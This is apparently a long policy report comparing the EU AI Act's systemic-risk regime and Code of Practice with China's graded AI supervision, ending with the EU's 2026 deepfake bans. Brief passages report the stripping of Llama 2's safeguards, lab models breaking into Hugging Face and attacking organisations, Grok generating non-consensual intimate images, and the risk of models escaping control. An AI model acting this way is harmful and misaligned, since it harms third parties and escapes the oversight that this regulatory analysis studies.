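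ChatGPT made the problem familiar to the public and to legislators. Millions of people were soon using one product to write code, summarise contracts and ask for medical advice, and other companies were building their own products on the same models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the final approach that December. Chatbots helped to shift an existing debate from general-purpose systems to the models beneath them.

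The EU AI Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. The chapter places duties on a model's developer regardless of how customers use the model, and developers of the most capable models have further duties.

Ebers considers these further duties inconsistent with a risk-based approach. If a model has no fixed use, nobody can estimate the probability of a particular harm, so it is hard to say which risks its developer must reduce. He has a point under the Act's own definition of risk. But the same difficulty affects every danger that appears before a model has a use, and a law limited to harms with a known probability would leave developers to decide how to handle those dangers.

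## Why does EU law speak of systemic risk for the largest models?

The EU's heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". Bank supervisors used the term long before the AI Act, for the danger that trouble at one institution will spread and bring down others. EU legislators gave it a different meaning, which affects what developers have to look for and which remedies officials can use.

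### How one bank endangers the rest

Banks lend to each other, hold similar assets and depend on the same services. Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a shock can spread through these links, as when one bank fails to repay its debts and harms the banks that lent to it. A shock can also hit many institutions at once because they rely on the same models. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, international capital rules relied heavily on credit rating agencies, and when the agencies misjudged risks, the banks that trusted them made the same mistakes.

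The owners of a bank bear only part of the cost of its failure. Suppose a strategy earns a bank €100 million a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of collapse, which would cost the owners €2 billion and everybody else €15 billion. In millions of euros:

owners' expected gain = 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 80

society's expected gain = 100 − 0.01 × (2,000 + 15,000) = −70

The owners would choose the strategy even though it makes society poorer on average.

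After 2008, governments used this gap between private and public cost to justify special rules for large banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, has published a list of globally important banks since 2011. According to Keller and colleagues, the main criteria for systemic importance are size, links to other institutions, and how easily others could replace the services. A bank on the list must hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, so that it is less likely to fail and its owners pay more if it does. Supervisors run stress tests to check whether banks would survive shocks such as a deep recession. Large banks must also prepare plans, often called living wills, that would let the authorities wind them down without a public rescue.

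### The Act's definition and the compute presumption

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

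The 2010 EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. The AI Act's definition instead concerns how far harm from a powerful model could spread, without naming a system that might break down.

Legislators needed a way to recognise such models before anyone had used them, and chose the amount of computation. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers often estimate the total from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of tokens in the training data:

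training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold of 10^25. A model half that size trained on the same data would fall below it.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It may consider test results, the number of users and other criteria, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

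The EU's threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the danger the model poses. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which it had previously refused to do. Training Llama 2 took less than a tenth of the operations in the EU's threshold. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence that safeguards are easy to remove than that this model could cause a catastrophe.

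The threshold can also cover too many models. In 2023 only a few were thought to exceed it, but more do each year as computing becomes cheaper. Some of these are no longer among the most advanced, and their providers have good grounds to ask for an exception. The threshold's advantage is that a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed it, whereas capabilities cannot be tested until the model exists.

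### From the duty to the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the equipment that holds them. These duties add to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

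The Act does not explain how to do these things. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
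- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The Commission mentioned these threats alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control when it announced the start of enforcement, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a provider sets measurable levels, based at least partly on what a model can do, and finds out which level its own model has reached. It must then add a safety margin for errors in its tests, for improvements after testing and for safeguards that may not work as well as hoped. Suppose a provider draws a line at 50 successes in 100 hacking exercises. Its model succeeds in 42, but the testers think that better tools might have added 10:

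test result + safety margin = 42 + 10 = 52

The provider should treat the model as having crossed the line, although it scored below 50 in the test.

Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take suitable measures before going on. They can add safeguards, restrict access, keep the model off the market or withdraw it. They then assess the risks again.

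The Code is stricter than the promises companies made in Seoul because it requires a safety margin and they did not. Signatories also send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These rules are closer than most of the Act's four tiers to riskification, with its emphasis on precaution. But the provider still chooses its own levels and the size of its margin, and no official has to approve the result before release.

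### Who signed, and what has the Commission enforced?

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

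Signing does not prove compliance either. The European Parliament's researchers note that only official European standards create a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company can be fined solely for refusing to supply information.

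The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. His firm represents providers, and he describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

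In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers concern a model's availability on the market, and none of them expressly allows officials to stop a training run.

The first hard case concerns laboratory tests in the summer of 2026, during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many such incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what each company changed afterwards. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations,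 which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report includes the opposing argument that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed the Act's reach since at least October. Both sides can rely on the Act's text, which exempts development before release but also requires providers to address risks from a model's development. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will be weakest before release, when a dangerous ability first appears.

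Resources are another limit. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results itself. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but they describe the Code's design accurately.

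### Did the word come from finance?

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models. It listed risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, but did not group them under the word "systemic". The term entered the law during the closed negotiations that followed. In December 2023 the Council announced the political agreement and described the most powerful models as able to "disseminate systemic risks along the value chain". Neither the article that defines the term nor the preamble gives a source for it.

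The AI Act probably borrowed the term from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks", which include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health. The AI Act's definition repeats the phrase, adding "reasonably" before "foreseeable", and covers many of the same subjects.

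Another clue is a threshold that the AI Act shares with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the market power of large platforms. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Digital Markets Act uses the same figure but counts business users active over a year.

The best-supported explanation is that the AI Act took the term "systemic risk" from platform regulation. No comparable evidence ties the Act's definition directly to banking law. Finance had already made the term familiar to EU legislators and may have influenced the platform law, but the published record does not prove that it did.

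### Which bank rules have a counterpart?

| Rule for large banks | Closest rule for AI models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Official list of important banks | Presumption at 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Depends mainly on a model's capabilities, not on links between firms |
| Extra capital | None | Developers need not set money aside for harm to others |
| Stress tests | Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave | Developers design and run most tests, though the Commission can run its own |
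| Plan for orderly failure | Rules on restricting or withdrawing a model | Developers need not plan for customers who depend on it |

The missing capital requirement matters because it was the most direct way to address the gap between private and public losses. A developer that releases a risky model earns the income, while others would bear most of the harm from a large cyberattack. Compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund could narrow the gap, but no realistic fund would cover a pandemic, so regulation of the worst dangers has to rely more on prevention than banking regulation does.

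Without a plan for orderly failure, the Commission could find it hard to use its strongest power, which is to recall a model. If hospitals, banks and public offices all depended on one model, a sudden recall would itself cause serious disruption, and officials might hesitate to order it. Governments faced the same difficulty with banks that had become too important to close. Living wills, which are plans for winding down a failing bank, were meant to make closure a credible option, and a similar plan for moving customers to another model would make a recall more credible.

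### What each meaning leaves out

Keller and colleagues argue that the proposed AI Act left financial systemic risk out of its "high risk" category. Their chapter covers developments up to February 2023, before legislators added the rules on systemic risk. They worried about many firms depending on the same AI. A few technology companies supply much of the financial sector, so a fault at one could disrupt many banks at once. Standardised models trained on similar data could also lead banks to make the same mistake at the same time.

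Suppose 20 banks use one supplier's program to decide when to sell bonds. The program is reliable at each bank, and any loss there would be small. But if prices fall sharply, all 20 may sell at once and push prices down further, which causes the program to sell again. A review of the program at any single bank would not reveal this danger. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers software that judges whether an individual is creditworthy, but not software that decides when to sell bonds.

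They argue that a law can be neutral about technology and still cover this risk, and that proportionality does not justify leaving it out, because existing financial rules did not deal with it either. Since January 2025, EU law has partly addressed the concern by letting financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the sector. This oversight helps with outages but not with the risk of banks all selling at once.

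The final Act's rules on systemic risk do not close the gap. The bond-selling program could be far too weak to count as a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities. Even where several banks rely on a model that does qualify, its developer must assess the risk and may know little about how the banks trade. Bank supervisors can collect information from many institutions and look for dangers across all of them. The AI Act assigns most of that work to individual providers, so it requires little study of the system as a whole, despite using the word "systemic".

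The word "systemic" can also draw attention away from dangers that do not depend on links between firms. A model that helped one person release a pathogen could kill millions even if no harm passed from one company to another. An unreleased model that escaped during a test would have no commercial customers through whom the harm could spread. A provider could therefore argue that such an event does not fit the clause about the value chain.

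The Code largely avoids this problem. Its four named risks include weapons and loss of control, and under its terms the ability to set off a chain of other harms may make a risk systemic but is not required. The ambiguity of "systemic" therefore matters little for companies that follow the Code, but more for a company that refuses to sign and relies on the definition alone.

### Regulating a model before it has a use

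The strongest argument for the borrowed term is that tying systemic risk to a model's capabilities and reach let legislators impose duties without predicting what any customer would do. Because models can develop abilities that nobody planned, such as ChatGPT's skill at chess, Arbel and colleagues recommend precautionary regulation of AI as a technology, including during research. They call this "systemic regulation", which gives "systemic" a third meaning.

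The term also suited the politics of late 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in general and favoured codes of conduct. A category limited to the most capable models, with a code of practice to explain the duties, was acceptable to both sides. There was also a precedent for designation in EU law, which already placed heavier duties on the largest banks and online platforms.

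These advantages came mostly from creating a separate category, which legislators could have given another name. "Catastrophic risk" would have described weapons and loss of control more plainly, but it would have fitted manipulation and threats to fundamental rights less well. Governments that already thought the rules excessive might also have found that name harder to accept.

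## How does China grade AI risk?

China grades AI risk on a five-level scale, but the grades don't carry legal duties yet. Its binding rules are separate from the scale and apply mainly to services that could influence public opinion. They include a government check before a chatbot goes public. The scale and the rules both follow a principle that Chinese officials call classified and graded supervision (*fenlei fenji*). Regulators classify something by type and grade it by how much harm it could do.

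A future law could tie the duties to the risk grades. In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, China relies on narrower rules and technical standards.

### Five levels for computer networks

The principle comes from cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires network operators to follow a graded protection scheme with five levels. An operator works out who would suffer, and how badly, if its system failed or an attacker took it over.

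| Who or what would suffer | Some harm | Serious harm | Very serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Harm to individuals alone never puts a system above level 2, while any harm to national security puts it at level 3 or higher. Operators must register systems at level 2 or higher with the police, and a level 3 system needs a security test every year.

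The Data Security Law of 2021 applied the same method to data. Officials grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the damage a leak or alteration would cause. "Important" data needs stricter protection, and "core" data needs the strictest. Ministries then adapted the method to their own industries. In 2023, for example, the industry ministry, MIIT, proposed a system for companies that connect factories to the internet, which would sort them by type and protect them by grade.

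AI does not fit this tradition neatly, because a chatbot can do harm while working as its operator intended. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, acknowledges that older methods for managing network and data security are hard to adapt to AI, whose risks take more forms and are harder to test.

### A test before a chatbot goes public

Regulators first applied the principle to algorithms. Rules in force since March 2022 require the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, to grade recommendation algorithms by their influence on public opinion, their number of users and how far they steer people's behaviour, among other criteria. Only the first of these triggers the main duties. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm within ten working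 days of launch.

The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes them as China's first rules specific to generative AI. Article 3 calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision by class and grade, and Article 16 leaves ministries to write grading rules for their own sectors. The Measures contain no grades. Article 17 instead repeats the security assessment and filing duties for services that can shape public opinion.

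China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explained in February 2024 how to test a generative model. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable for it to pass. Unacceptable answers include those that incite the overthrow of the state, discriminate or breach privacy.

This process is stricter than the word "filing" suggests. Developers of large models must file before the government allows them to offer their products, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. More than 700 generative models had completed registration by the end of 2025, as China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* reports, and agents reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing.

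The Chinese government can therefore hold back a public chatbot, a stronger power over release than any in the EU's four tiers. But the filing requirement depends on influence over the public, and the Measures do not cover research or internal use. A model that designs molecules inside a chemical company could be far more dangerous than a chatbot and still need no filing.

Ethics rules cover some of that earlier work by requiring a second review by outside experts for certain research projects. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, these projects include the development of systems that can mobilise the public, and of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks.

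### How the Safety Governance Framework acquired grades

In September 2024 TC260 published a broader document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, under the CAC's guidance. The framework is "based on the notion of risk management" and matches types of risk with technical and managerial remedies. It separates risks inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, from risks in its use, such as fraud. TC260 suggested that officials grade AI systems and register those above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but it did not specify the level. DLA Piper pointed out in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) that the document only categorised risks, whereas the EU had attached requirements to its tiers.

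Some Chinese lawyers saw the same gap. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, a 2024 article on graded governance, concluded that the idea had taken shape in China but nobody had written the concrete rules. It recommended a dedicated AI law with duties for each grade, and cited the EU's AI Act as a model.

TC260 supplied the grades, though not the duties, in a second version in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it grades risk by three criteria:

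- the application scenario, meaning where people use the AI and for what;
- the level of intelligence;
- the scale of use.

A model would score low on scenario and scale if it helped one novelist with dialogue, and much higher if it gave medical advice to a whole province. TC260 combined purpose, capabilities and reach in one grading system. The EU's four tiers depend mainly on intended purpose, and legislators had to add separate rules for a model's capabilities and reach.

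The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. In Chinese, the top four have the same names as the grades the country's emergency law gives to floods, industrial accidents and epidemics, so officials already know the terms.

Framework 2.0 does not prescribe specific measures for each grade. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the framework is not binding and that TC260 left sector regulators to adapt the grades. They call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". A bank regulator and a health ministry could therefore require quite different safeguards for a "major" risk, or none.

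### From a grade to a safeguard

TC260 began to fill this gap with a draft practice guide, TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). An organisation that plans to use AI first considers whether the application is necessary and reasonable. It then identifies the risks, grades the application from 1 to 5, and assesses the "maturity" of every company that will build or run it, meaning how well each can manage AI safety. The rule that links the two is simple:

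maturity level of each company ≥ grade of the application

Suppose a hospital wants a program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and the program receives grade 4. The developer has maturity level 4, but the hospital's computing department has only level 2, so the hospital must improve the department or have someone else run the program.

Under this rule, even a grade 5 application, which has an extremely serious risk, may go ahead if the companies involved are good enough. The guide still gives planners a reason to stop earlier, because they must justify the application before they start, and a system that falls far short in its safety tests goes back to the design stage.

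TC260 also provides for systems that change after release, which the EU's classification by intended purpose handles badly. Operators should repeat the safety tests every year, and after a serious incident or a marked change in a system's setting, intelligence or scale. If the safeguards no longer work, operators return to the planning stage, where grading takes place. If an office agent started screening job applicants, for example, its operator would have reason to test it again, even if its maker never mentioned recruitment.

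A draft national standard followed, which Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, dates to 15 July 2026. As China Briefing describes it, developers and operators classify an application by its setting, its task and its intelligence, then grade it by the probability and severity of harm. Scale is no longer a separate criterion, though the number of people affected presumably counts towards severity. The strictest result decides the overall grade:

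overall grade = highest grade among the application's risks

A delivery robot might pose a low risk to computer networks (1), a moderate risk through the information it gives (2) and a major risk to pedestrians (4). Its overall grade is 4, the highest of the three. An average would be about 2.3 and understate the danger to pedestrians.

### Do the grades bind anyone?

The five grades impose no binding duties. TC260's practice guides are only guidance, as Morrison Foerster explain, and the draft standard is a type that China normally recommends rather than requires. But regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding law. China Briefing also expects state-owned companies to demand compliance in their tenders, so their suppliers may have to comply.

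Voluntary standards can also become law quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect China's framework to become binding much faster than NIST's. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content as a precedent. TC260 included labelling standards in its plans of January 2025, and they took effect that year. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking labelling rules. Mills also reports that TC260's third version of the framework, published that September, covers AI agents and open-source models.

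Judges have begun to vary companies' duties without using the five grades. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on liability for AI. People harmed by generative software must show that its provider was at fault, but according to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots. A system's autonomy already affects who pays for an accident, although its "intelligence" score has no legal force.

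### China's grades and the EU pyramid

The table compares the EU's four risk tiers with China's risk grades and the binding rules that apply alongside them.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | Health, safety and fundamental rights | National security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations |
| Who classifies | Legislators list uses, and providers find their product on the list | Developers and operators grade each application, under the draft standard |
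| What comes before release | Usually the provider's own conformity assessment | Security assessment and filing for public services that can shape opinion |
| What the law forbids | Nine AI practices | Certain content and a few services |
| Where loss of control belongs | Binding rules for the most capable models, outside the four tiers | The same voluntary framework as other risks |
| Whether duties attach to tiers or grades | Yes, though those for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest | Not yet |

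The first row explains much of the rest. CAC's draft rules on human-like chatbots, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), put national security and the public interest ahead of individual rights. The EU's Act excludes systems used only for national security, which remains the responsibility of member states. A chatbot that gave a frank account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would probably fail a Chinese safety test, but European regulators would not consider that account a harm to prevent.

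China's draft would classify risk more flexibly than the EU, which Ebers criticised for sorting products by closed lists. Companies would assess each application themselves, although they have a commercial interest in a low grade. Because they would have to take the highest grade, they could not average away a serious danger, but they could still underestimate it.

China forbids particular kinds of content and adds prohibitions one regulation at a time, whereas the EU has a single list of banned practices. For example, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that regulators finalized rules in 2026 that ban virtual partner services for minors.

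### Loss of control in Chinese documents

In the first version of its framework, TC260 listed the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable last, among the ethical risks. A year later, TC260 put human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI. Framework 2.0 calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. It also provides for restoring an earlier version of the software. Under the 2026 draft guide, organisations should plan such measures before they design a system.

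According to China Daily, TC260's Framework 2.0 also describes how extremists could use a model's general scientific knowledge, together with document-search tools, to design and make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. One remedy is to remove sensitive material from training data, which happens before the model exists and therefore before any rule on its use applies.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that ordinary risk management is enough. Weng (翁), a doctoral researcher at the Communist Party's Central Party School, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that existing studies treat AI too much like any other social risk. Weng proposes starting from the worst case, an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster, and designing safety thresholds and backup systems for it. This argument is close to the Western complaint that risk language makes catastrophe look routine, though Weng wants stricter engineering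 rather than a halt.

*基于可判定性理论的人工智能系统安全风险分类*, a Chinese paper from 2026, proposes grading safety problems by what people can prove about them. At the first level, engineers can prove in advance that a system is safe. At the second, they can discover only afterwards that it is unsafe. At the third, they cannot be sure of discovering that it is unsafe even afterwards. The paper concludes that governance should rely less on proof before release and more on controls during operation, such as isolation, human approval and a final kill switch.

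By this argument, a test of 1,000 questions is weak because it samples a chatbot's behaviour and proves nothing about the rest. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the danger in time and the system has not already copied itself elsewhere.

It is hard to tell how much weight the government gives these dangers. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and note that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding rules so far. They think China still puts development ahead of safety in practice. They also observe that AI that escapes human control would also escape the party's, which gives party leaders their own reason to take the danger seriously.

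### Risk grading as diplomacy

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) emphasises the initiative's call to prevent risks and make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The initiative also proposes testing AI by level of risk and managing it by class and grade, so China was promoting its domestic principle internationally two years before TC260 settled on five grades. The same text opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American export controls.

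China repeated the proposal for classified and graded management in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi and a vice foreign minister promoted the organization again that autumn, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found the details sparse.

The CAC has linked the framework to the same campaign. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement of the second version, in which the CAC traced the first version to the 2023 initiative and promised cooperation across borders. TC260 issued both versions in English and Chinese.

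Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the framework is mainly for Chinese officials and companies. Chinese authorities released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week. A week later, at the United Nations, they introduced an initiative to spread the use of AI. The two researchers see the framework as an example for other countries to follow rather than as groundwork for a specific agreement.

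### Do the same words help governments agree?

Framework 2.0 and the EU's Code of Practice both cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so negotiators who already share the idea of a risk assessment can start with those risks. China Briefing suggests that multinationals could reuse risk registers and monitoring systems they built for the EU, but warns them not to assume that the two regulatory systems are equivalent.

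The overlap shrinks once officials have to act. Guo and Zhang found that "filing" was among the words most closely associated with *anquan* (safety or security) in Chinese texts, while the EU's network of terms centred on conformity assessment. If the EU and China agreed to exchange safety test results, many of the Chinese results could turn out to be measures of political content.

Dong (2025) argues that scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI is dangerous and then return to competing because defining AI risk "has itself become a new arena for international competition". In Dong's view, nobody can measure AI's greatest danger as physicists measure the blast of a bomb, so governments and companies promote definitions that suit them. Tsinghua University republished the commentary, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, from the state-owned *China Daily*.

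Dong gives examples from the United States, Europe, China and industry. American talk of existential risk from frontier models portrays Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its expertise as a regulator. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Companies also benefit when they choose safety tests on which their models perform well.

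Including China makes the argument more persuasive, but it proves less than it may seem to, because a definition of risk can serve somebody's interests and still be correct. For example, American companies may gain from talk of dangerous frontier models, but one of those models did break into Hugging Face. Dong accepts that safeguards matter however people define risk.

Dong concludes that a unified framework is "neither achievable nor necessary" and that countries should try different systems and learn from one another. This is sensible for recruitment software or chatbots, where one country's mistake mostly harms its own people, but riskier for a pathogen or an escaped model, which could harm people everywhere before anyone learned from the experiment. For those dangers, governments could agree on something narrower than a definition, such as a duty to warn each other when a model escapes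 from a test.

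## Where can a risk-based system place a ban?

The obvious place for a ban is the top tier. The EU's AI Act puts its prohibited practices there and sets its heaviest fines for them, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

### What the AI Act forbids, and what it lets through

The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices, but the law has ten entries because it lists intimate images and child abuse material separately. The table shows the eight older entries, which have applied since February 2025. It follows *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended text.

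| Banned practice | Condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by hidden or deceptive techniques | Must distort their behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Must also distort behaviour and make significant harm likely |
| Social scoring | Must lead to treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting |
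| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases | Must use untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexuality | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired data, or sorting biometric data in police work |
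| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Allowed for three purposes |

Some of these conditions narrow the ban considerably. Police may not use software that labels a man a likely burglar based only on his personality, but they may use software to help them assess his involvement in a break-in if they already have his fingerprints from the broken window.

The ban on live identification has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in certain serious crimes. To search for an abducted child with the cameras at a railway station, for example, they need a national law that permits such searches. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a court or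 an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Whoever approves the search must weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm it might prevent against its consequences for everyone who walks past the cameras. The ban therefore works as a licensing system for the police, in which approval depends on a risk assessment.

Other exclusions apply to the whole list. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it places no duties on people who use AI privately. It also exempts research before release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

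### How a practice gets onto the list

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned four kinds of practice: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live identification by police. The final list had eight. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits EU data protection bodies and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now with an important role in defending fundamental rights while legislators negotiated the Act.

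Adding a ban to the EU's AI Act now takes new legislation. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses, or the computing threshold for the largest models, on its own authority unless Parliament or the Council objects. It has no such power over the list of bans. It must assess every year whether that list needs changing, but it can only report its findings and propose an amendment.

A scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, prompted the 2026 additions. In late December 2025, the social network X introduced picture editing through Grok, which The Record reports generated millions of intimate images of people who had not consented. According to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (2026), regulators quickly opened investigations under the EU's platform and data protection laws, while others called for new legislation.

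EU legislators happened to have a suitable bill before them, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The proposal contained no new prohibition, but the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) gives part of the credit to a group of 57 members of Parliament. Government comments published by the Council of the European Union show some disagreement about timing. Ireland supported a ban, while Finland objected that new prohibitions could delay a law that companies needed well before August. The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but that vote covered the whole law and does not measure support for the ban alone. The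 prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal began.

The bans cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. According to the European Union, the ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, images of invented people or, if the patient consents, medical images such as mammograms. An organisation that uses AI breaks the rules only if it sets out to make forbidden material. Under the ban on child sexual abuse material, investigators and people who test a system's safeguards can rely on exceptions in national law.

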